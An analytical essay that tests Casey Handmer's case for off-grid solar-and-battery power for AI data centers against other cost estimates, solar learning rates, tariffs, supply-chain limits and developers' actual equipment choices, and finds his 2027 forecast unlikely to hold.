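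Solar loses badly at typical American prices. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026), which analyzes a hypothetical 627 MW data center in West Texas, puts installed solar at $1,118 per kilowatt and batteries at about $210 per kilowatt-hour. These prices bring the sum to $1,391, nearly three times the limit. Handmer's design would cost about $20 million per megawatt, and solar would lose even if the batteries were free.

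Nearly all of this difference comes from the price of solar, since the two battery prices almost match. Handmer told Patel that panels cost 8 cents a watt before tariffs, or $80 per kilowatt, and Patel replied that they cost about a dollar a watt installed. Handmer answered that everything other than the panels "should be less than that". His $200 per kilowatt is thus a target for cheaper construction, which Terraform is working on, not a price a data center developer could expect to pay in 2026. Switching to direct current would close only a small part of the gap, since it saves 18% in Newkirk and colleagues' model and Handmer needs the price of installed solar to fall by about 80%.

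Handmer and Weickert's estimate for gas power is also debatable. The commodities consultancy CRU puts the full cost of gas power in the United States at about $57 per MWh, barely more than they assume for fuel alone. Without the cost of building the plant, CRU's figure falls to about $25 per MWh for fuel and operation. With fuel and operation at that price, ten years of gas power would cost about $4.7 million per megawatt, less than solar even at Handmer's prices.

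The post also counts a dollar of gas bought in year ten the same as a dollar spent on panels at the start. At the 7% discount rate that Newkirk and colleagues use, the post's gas option would cost $5.9 million in today's money, about the same as solar. But the comparison covers only ten years, and panels can last 25. A longer comparison would favor solar, even after paying for new batteries.

Gas also needs backup, which the post leaves out. S&P Global estimates that a single gas plant is out of service about 9% of the time, or 33 days a year. Building the 30% to 70% extra generating capacity that the IEA allows for would add roughly $0.8 million to $1.8 million per megawatt. Solar at $200 per kilowatt would therefore be competitive with gas, but the costs are too close to claim that solar is generally cheaper.

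### Solar with backup

*Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a December 2024 paper by Baranko, Campbell, Hausfather, McWalter and Ransohoff, proposed off-grid data centers that get 90% of their energy from solar and 10% from gas. Handmer's design uses no gas. He told Patel that he had been a minority voice on the paper because he thought data centers could run on 100% solar.

The gas generators would run during the rare long cloudy spells. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, explains that they replace many batteries that would otherwise sit idle most of the year. The 500 MW version has 19.7 square miles of solar, or about 25 acres per megawatt. This is more land than Handmer allows for a site with no gas, but at Newkirk and colleagues' spacing it would hold only about 6 MW of panels per megawatt of demand, compared with Handmer's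 15.

Patel put a similar argument to Handmer, citing the blogger Austin Vernon. If generators supplied 10% of the power in winter, the site would need 60% fewer panels. In the 2026 design, that removes 9 MW of panels per megawatt. At $200 per kilowatt, those panels cost $1.8 million, less than the $2.5 million that Handmer and Weickert allow for a turbine, although a cheaper diesel generator might still be worthwhile. At S&P Global's price, the panels cost $10 million, and backup is clearly the better choice. The case for 100% solar therefore depends on the same optimistic panel price as the case for solar over gas.

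Even with backup, solar costs more than gas in the proposal's figures. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, by the same five authors in North American Clean Energy, puts the premium for 90% solar at $23 per MWh. A system with 44% solar costs almost the same as gas alone.

Hydrogen could do the same job as gas. A site would use its surplus solar power in summer to make hydrogen, store it in underground salt caverns and turn it back into electricity in winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) estimates that this would save a 1 GW data center $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone. Handmer's entire solar and battery plant for 1 GW would cost $6 billion, or $600 million a year over ten years, so on his figures hydrogen couldn't save that much. The study must assume much higher prices, a stricter standard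 of reliability, or both. Hydrogen storage would also limit the data center to places with suitable salt deposits.

### Other estimates of the cost

In *Beyond the Grid*, Curcio (2026) compares a grid connection with nine ways of generating power at a data center and concludes that "nothing beats the wire" on cost. He includes the standby charges a site pays to keep the grid available and allows for data center demand raising grid prices. The table shows his result alongside the others, with Handmer and Weickert's totals divided by ten years of output.

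| Source | Solar design | Solar, per MWh | Alternative, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmer and Weickert | Panels and batteries in Texas | $68 | Gas, $84 |
| S&P Global | Panels and batteries in West Texas | $130 | Gas, $61 |
| Newkirk and colleagues | DC panels and batteries in West Texas, 99% uptime | $270 | Grid in Houston, $55 |
| North American Clean Energy | 90% solar, 10% gas | $23 more than gas | Not given |
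| CRU | Off-grid renewables, 98% firm | At least 57% more than gas | Gas, $57 |
| Curcio | Not given | Not given | Gas on site, $114; grid, $92 |

Every other source that prices solar against gas here finds solar more expensive. S&P Global's design has only 4.3 MW of panels per megawatt of load, which can't supply the full load through several cloudy days. Covering those days would raise its figure further. Newkirk and colleagues' estimate is four times Handmer's for a plant of the same general kind. They assume conventional construction prices, a 7% annual cost of capital, one battery replacement, and chips that can't slow down when power runs short. The last assumption makes their estimate too high for a flexible data center, but it can't account for most of the gap.

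Curcio's slogan overstates his disagreement with Handmer. He finds that four-hour batteries can supply only about 18% of a site's energy over a year, but Handmer's batteries last 15 hours. Curcio also agrees with Handmer that the wait for a grid connection matters more than the price of electricity.

Newkirk and colleagues count the wait for power as a cost, adding the $2.40 in rent that each H100 could have earned for every hour of delay. They assume that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas turbine plant about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state. Solar on direct current then becomes the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or 55% if a gas plant takes only three years. The grid is still cheapest in East Texas, where electricity prices are low and connections are relatively quick.

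This probably overstates the cost of waiting, because a company that expects a delay can postpone buying its chips and lose only the profit on them. Spread over five years, Handmer's $50,000 per kilowatt comes to about $1.14 an hour for a chip that draws one kilowatt, which leaves a profit of $1.26 out of the $2.40. In the median location, solar beats the grid only if an hour of delay costs at least $1.61 per chip. A leading AI company that earns much more than the rental price would still gain from building solar sooner, but a company that rents out its chips might do better to wait for the grid. The study also leaves out gas engines and fuel cells, so it doesn't compare solar with the fastest gas plants.

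## Whether solar deployment can keep pace with AI demand

Handmer expects solar power to keep getting cheaper because factories improve as they make more panels. He told Patel that each doubling of cumulative panel production cuts the cost by 43%. His 2024 post puts this learning rate at 44% for panels and 23% for batteries, whose manufacturing is more complex and less mature. He says that panel production doubles every 2 to 2.5 years and that lower prices bring in enough new buyers to pay for the next doubling.

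This cycle can continue only if unit sales grow enough to offset falling prices. If unit sales double while the price drops 43%, total spending on panels rises by 14% (2 × 0.57 = 1.14). If unit sales grow by only 60%, spending shrinks by 9%, and manufacturers have less money for new factories.

A 43% drop every 2 to 2.5 years is 20% to 25% a year. Handmer told Patel 15% to 20%, which is lower than his learning rate implies. For batteries, the 2024 post gives annual savings in the mid-to-high teens. At a 23% learning rate, production has to double about every 19 months for even a 15% annual drop.

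### Why learning rates differ

Estimates that use panel prices since the 1970s usually put the learning rate at 20% to 25%. Estimates of around 40% usually use prices from the mid-2000s onward. A shortage of purified silicon kept prices high until about 2008, and by 2024 Chinese companies had built so many factories that they were selling panels at a loss. A trend line from the shortage to the glut is steeper than the long-run one, partly because it includes the collapse of profit margins. But most of the world's panels are only a few years old, which is a reason to give recent data more weight.

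If each doubling cuts the price of installed solar by 43%, it would take about three doublings to get from S&P Global's $1,118 per kilowatt to Handmer's $200. If each cuts it by 20%, it would take nearly eight. With a doubling every 2.5 years, the price would reach $200 in about 8 years at the faster rate and about 19 at the slower one.

Even the longer estimate may be too optimistic, because these learning rates are for panels, not whole solar farms. At Handmer's price, panels account for only $80 of the $1,118. Much of the rest is labor, mounting and wiring, and past panel prices are a poor guide to whether those will get cheaper.

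### The slowdown in 2026

Handmer told Patel that forecasters keep wrongly predicting the end of solar's growth, and that adoption, production and price cuts were all accelerating. The record up to 2025 supports much of this. The world's installed solar capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026 after tripling in four years, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. At that rate, capacity doubles about every 2.5 years.

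Annual installations then stopped growing. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that the trade group SolarPower Europe expects 612 GW in 2026, down 8% from 2025 and the first fall in over 20 years. Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 649 GW and said the industry was "entering a low-growth phase". At 612 GW a year, cumulative capacity would take nearly five years to double again, so a 43% learning rate would lower prices by only about 11% a year.

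The fall comes entirely from China, which installed 57% of the 2025 total and is on course to install 24% less after policy changes. SolarPower Europe expects growth of 11% in the Americas and 48% in the Middle East and Africa. Gombar reports in *Solar Set to Rule World's Power Supply* that BloombergNEF expects solar to become the world's largest source of electricity within six years. The slump in China leaves more panels for other buyers, including AI companies.

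### Panels and batteries for 100 GW of AI

Handmer's 2025 design has 10 MW of panels and 24 MWh of batteries for each megawatt of AI load, and the 2026 design has 15 of each. For 100 GW of AI, they require:

100 GW × 10 = 1,000 GW of panels, with 2,400 GWh of batteries

100 GW × 15 = 1,500 GW of panels, with 1,500 GWh of batteries

The table compares these totals with annual supply. The figure for American solar installations is an S&P Global projection. Particle News' *US clean power hit 50 GW record in 2025* reports the figures for American panel factories and batteries, which come from industry groups.

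| Annual supply | Amount | Years needed for 100 GW of AI |
|---|---|---|
| World solar installations, 2026 | 612 GW | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| World lithium-ion battery demand, 2024 | About 1,000 GWh | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| US solar installations, 2026 | 51 GW | 20 to 29 |
| US panel factory capacity | 65.5 GW | 15 to 23 |
| US grid batteries installed, 2025 | 46.5 GWh | 32 to 52 |

Worldwide, the panels are available. Factories, most of them in China, can make well over 1,000 GW a year, and at least 400 GW of that annual capacity is idle. The idle capacity alone could supply 1,000 GW in two and a half years. Battery factories also have spare capacity, although most of their output goes into cars.

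The United States could not do this at anything like its current pace of solar installation. Not all of the 100 GW will be American, but powering even the 50 GW of AI that EPRI forecasts for the country by 2030 would take all the solar capacity it installs in 10 to 15 years.

A further problem for Handmer is that AI's power requirements have been roughly doubling every year, while solar, by his figures, doubles every 2 to 2.5 years. Going from 30 GW to 60 GW of AI capacity during 2026 would take 300 to 450 GW of panels, or half to three-quarters of the world's installations. Another doubling in 2027 would take 600 to 900 GW, about as much as the whole world installs, or more. For solar to supply most new AI capacity for long, AI's growth would have to slow or solar's would have to speed up again.

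Gas or diesel backup would greatly reduce the solar capacity needed. With the 60% cut in panels that Patel suggested, 100 GW of AI would need 400 to 600 GW of panels. That is less than a year of installations worldwide, but still 8 to 12 years of installations in the US.

### Tariffs, tax credits and Chinese components

Handmer told Patel that even a 200% tariff on Chinese solar would not matter to a data center. At his panel price of 8 cents a watt, the tariff would add 16 cents a watt. With 15 MW of panels per megawatt of load, that adds $2.4 million, or 4%, to a site that costs about $56 million. A company with no other way to get power would pay it. But the added cost would exceed the $1.3 million advantage that solar has over gas in Handmer and Weickert's comparison.

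Handmer also thought importers might avoid such a tariff by buying through Vietnam. In 2025, however, the United States imposed duties on solar cells and panels from Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Cambodia, with rates above 200% for some producers.

Tax credits are disappearing too. According to the *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review* from SEIA, the American solar trade association, a law that President Trump signed in July 2025 limits the full credits to solar projects that began construction before July 4, 2026, or enter service by the end of 2027. Projects that met the construction deadline have four years to finish. A solar farm that breaks ground with its data center in 2027 would have to be running by the end of that year to qualify.

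Developers rushed to qualify. The US added 11.4 GW of solar in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier (Norman, 2026, *Safe harbour surge sees US add 11.4GW new solar PV in Q2*). Solar's share of new generating capacity still fell to 55% that quarter because so many fossil-fuel plants opened (Kennedy, 2026, *U.S. small-scale solar adds 1.6 GW in Q2*). The rush probably included some projects that developers would otherwise have built later.

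The 2025 law also denies credits to newer projects that buy too many components from companies with ties to China. Deloitte's *Year after OBBBA renewable market demand stays resilient* (2026) advises developers to check their exposure to these limits and to tariffs before committing money. The limits are especially hard to meet for batteries, because China makes nearly all of the world's lithium iron phosphate cells. AI companies can afford to give up the credits, but doing so makes gas more attractive.

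### An American supply chain in two years

Making a solar panel takes four main steps: purifying silicon, slicing it into wafers, turning the wafers into cells, and assembling the cells into a panel. Handmer told Patel that the United States could build factories for all four in two years or less if it started immediately and gave manufacturers unlimited funding. He said a new silicon refinery takes about 18 months. Patel objected that many of Handmer's predictions depend on the urgency of World War II.

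The objection was fair, because America's 65.5 GW of factory capacity covers only the last step in making solar panels. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *PV Chart of the Week*, reports that wafers are forecast to lag behind other parts of the American supply chain in 2027. A complete supply chain on the scale AI would need is very unlikely by August 2027, two years after the interview.

Handmer is right that AI companies could afford to build factories that make 100 GW of solar cells a year. Suniva, an American manufacturer, raised $825 million in 2026 for a factory in South Carolina that will make 4.5 GW of cells a year. At that price, 100 GW of annual capacity would cost about $18 billion, or roughly 2% of annual capital spending on AI. But his two-year estimate depends on someone investing that much, and nobody has done so.

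### Land and labor

Handmer says the western United States has 150 million acres of unpopulated desert, enough for 10 terawatts of AI at 15 acres per megawatt. At the spacing of an ordinary solar farm, the 2026 design needs about 63 acres per megawatt, so the same desert would support about 2.4 terawatts. That is still 24 times the 100 GW estimate, which would take 6.3 million acres, slightly more than the area of Vermont. Federal ownership and environmental rules make some of the desert unavailable, but there is enough land. Supplying 10 terawatts would also take 150,000 GW of panels, or about 245 years of world installations at the 2026 rate.

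Labor is a tighter limit. Steel River in Arkansas, which developer Cypress Creek began building in July 2026, will be the largest solar project in the country. EnergyTech's *Cypress Creek Breaks Ground on 5.4-GW Solar-Storage Hub to Power Google* says the project will support 700 construction jobs and have 2.5 GW of solar by 2029. Handmer's 1,000 to 1,500 GW equals 400 to 600 projects of that size. Building them all at once would take 280,000 to 420,000 workers for about three years. The whole American solar industry employs about 280,000 people. Simpler construction would reduce the number of workers needed.

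Steel River is also a useful check on Handmer's price. *Google's $3.5B solar project pushes US into new territory* (Storrow, 2026) puts the project's cost at $3.5 billion. Even if that covers all 2.5 GW of solar and the planned 2.9 GWh of batteries, the solar costs over $1,100 per kilowatt after subtracting the batteries at S&P Global's price.

### The forecast for 2027

In August 2025, Handmer predicted that most data centers breaking ground in 2027 would be "mostly solar". He cited calls from AI companies about projects of around 5 GW each. Although 2027 has not started, developers have already chosen equipment for many of their next sites.

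Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, checks developers' announcements against permits and equipment orders. Its February 2026 report, *Bypassing the Grid*, covers 46 American data centers with plans for 56 GW of behind-the-meter power. About 75% of the generating equipment Cleanview could identify runs on natural gas. Most press releases mentioned renewables, but almost none of the developers planned to build any in the short term.

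In June, Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, updated the count to 59 data centers and about 90 GW. Five manufacturers, all of which make gas engines, turbines or fuel cells, supply 94% of the equipment that has permits or is already on site. That leaves at most 6% for solar and everything else. Only about 2 GW was operating in June, but *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that this had nearly doubled by October. The October tracker counts only gas plants, so it can't be used to measure solar's share.

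The forecast will almost certainly be wrong, because most planned data center capacity in the United States will rely on the grid. Thomas's 90 GW of behind-the-meter projects is only a little over a quarter of the total. Even if all of those projects switched to solar, most new capacity would not be mostly solar in the sense of Handmer's off-grid design.

### Solar on site and solar through the grid

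A more generous count would include data centers whose owners buy solar power from elsewhere. Google will buy all the power from the first two phases of Steel River, which have 1.6 GW of solar. But the power will go to the Arkansas grid, not directly to Google's data centers, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Google to purchase 100% of output from the US's largest under-construction BESS*. Such contracts add clean power to the grid, but the data center still needs a grid connection and draws power from other plants at night. By Handmer's ratios, 1.6 GW of panels could run an off-grid data center of only about 110 to 160 MW.

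Google also has a $20 billion partnership with the developer Intersect Power to put data centers on the same land as clean generation and batteries, according to SEIA's *Why America's AI Leaders are Pumping Billions into Solar + Storage*. CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026) describes on-site battery storage at a Google campus near Haskell, Texas. These projects are closer to Handmer's idea, but a data center that shares land with a solar farm is not necessarily off-grid. The developer Crusoe plans 933 MW of gas generation for Google at Goodnight, another Texas campus.

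OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Milam County, Texas, is probably the largest AI site with a plan centered on solar. The developer, SB Energy, will power it with new solar and batteries, according to pv magazine usa's *SB Energy secures $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank* (2026). Running the campus entirely off-grid would take 12 to 18 GW of panels, about a quarter to a third of what the US is expected to install in 2026. It will almost certainly need the grid or gas as well.

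A $58.5 billion AI campus in Croatia, due to begin construction in 2027, is planned to have 500 MW of solar and 8 GWh of batteries on site, according to PV Tech's *Pantheon Atlas to build 500MW solar-plus-storage facility*. At Handmer's $50 per watt, a campus that expensive would draw more than 1 GW. Even in Texas sunshine, the panels would average 125 MW, about a tenth of the load.

Sites that run mainly on their own solar show that the design can work, but they are far smaller than a large AI campus. Crusoe's project in Nevada, which achieved 99.2% availability, uses old car batteries from the recycler Redwood Materials and panels from Erthos. It began with about 2,000 GPUs, which need only a few megawatts. Fierce Network describes the system as suitable for smaller data centers. Also in Nevada, the battery company FFD Power is building a fully off-grid solar system for a cryptocurrency-mining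 company, according to pv magazine's *Off-grid and on-site* (2026).

### Whether solar takes over when gas runs short

Handmer would probably reply that gas comes first and solar takes over once companies can't get enough turbines. When Patel asked him why developers were choosing gas, he answered, "We haven't completely exhausted the supply of turbines relative to GPUs." On this view, he was right that power for AI would move toward solar but wrong about when. Allsup (2026) reports in *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market* that renewables developers see early signs of a shift back toward cleaner power, although these developers have an obvious interest in saying so.

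Project Jupiter in New Mexico offers some support. Oracle and its partners have committed to 500 MW of renewables by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032. In September 2026, PV Tech reported that Oracle was looking for 2 GW. If all 2 GW were solar, its average output would be about 500 MW, a fifth of the capacity of the fuel cells planned for the campus.

But several developers have already run short of turbines or permits, and they found other ways to use gas. Project Jupiter's developers switched to gas-fed fuel cells even though the site is in a sunny desert. Crusoe is stronger evidence against Handmer's argument. It was already running a solar-powered data center when it told the aircraft maker Boom Supersonic that it had "bought all the turbines we can get". It then ordered 1.21 GW of turbines from Boom, which had never sold a power generation product.

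Handmer's argument would be further weakened if gas equipment stayed scarce through 2027 and developers still preferred to wait for it or for the grid. His argument would also fail if manufacturers expanded fast enough to end the shortage. Boom aims to make 4 GW of turbines a year by 2030, and the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy plans to double its annual output to 2 GW by the end of 2026. The best evidence for his argument would be an AI company ordering 10 GW or more of panels for a single 1 GW site with no gas plant and no grid connection.
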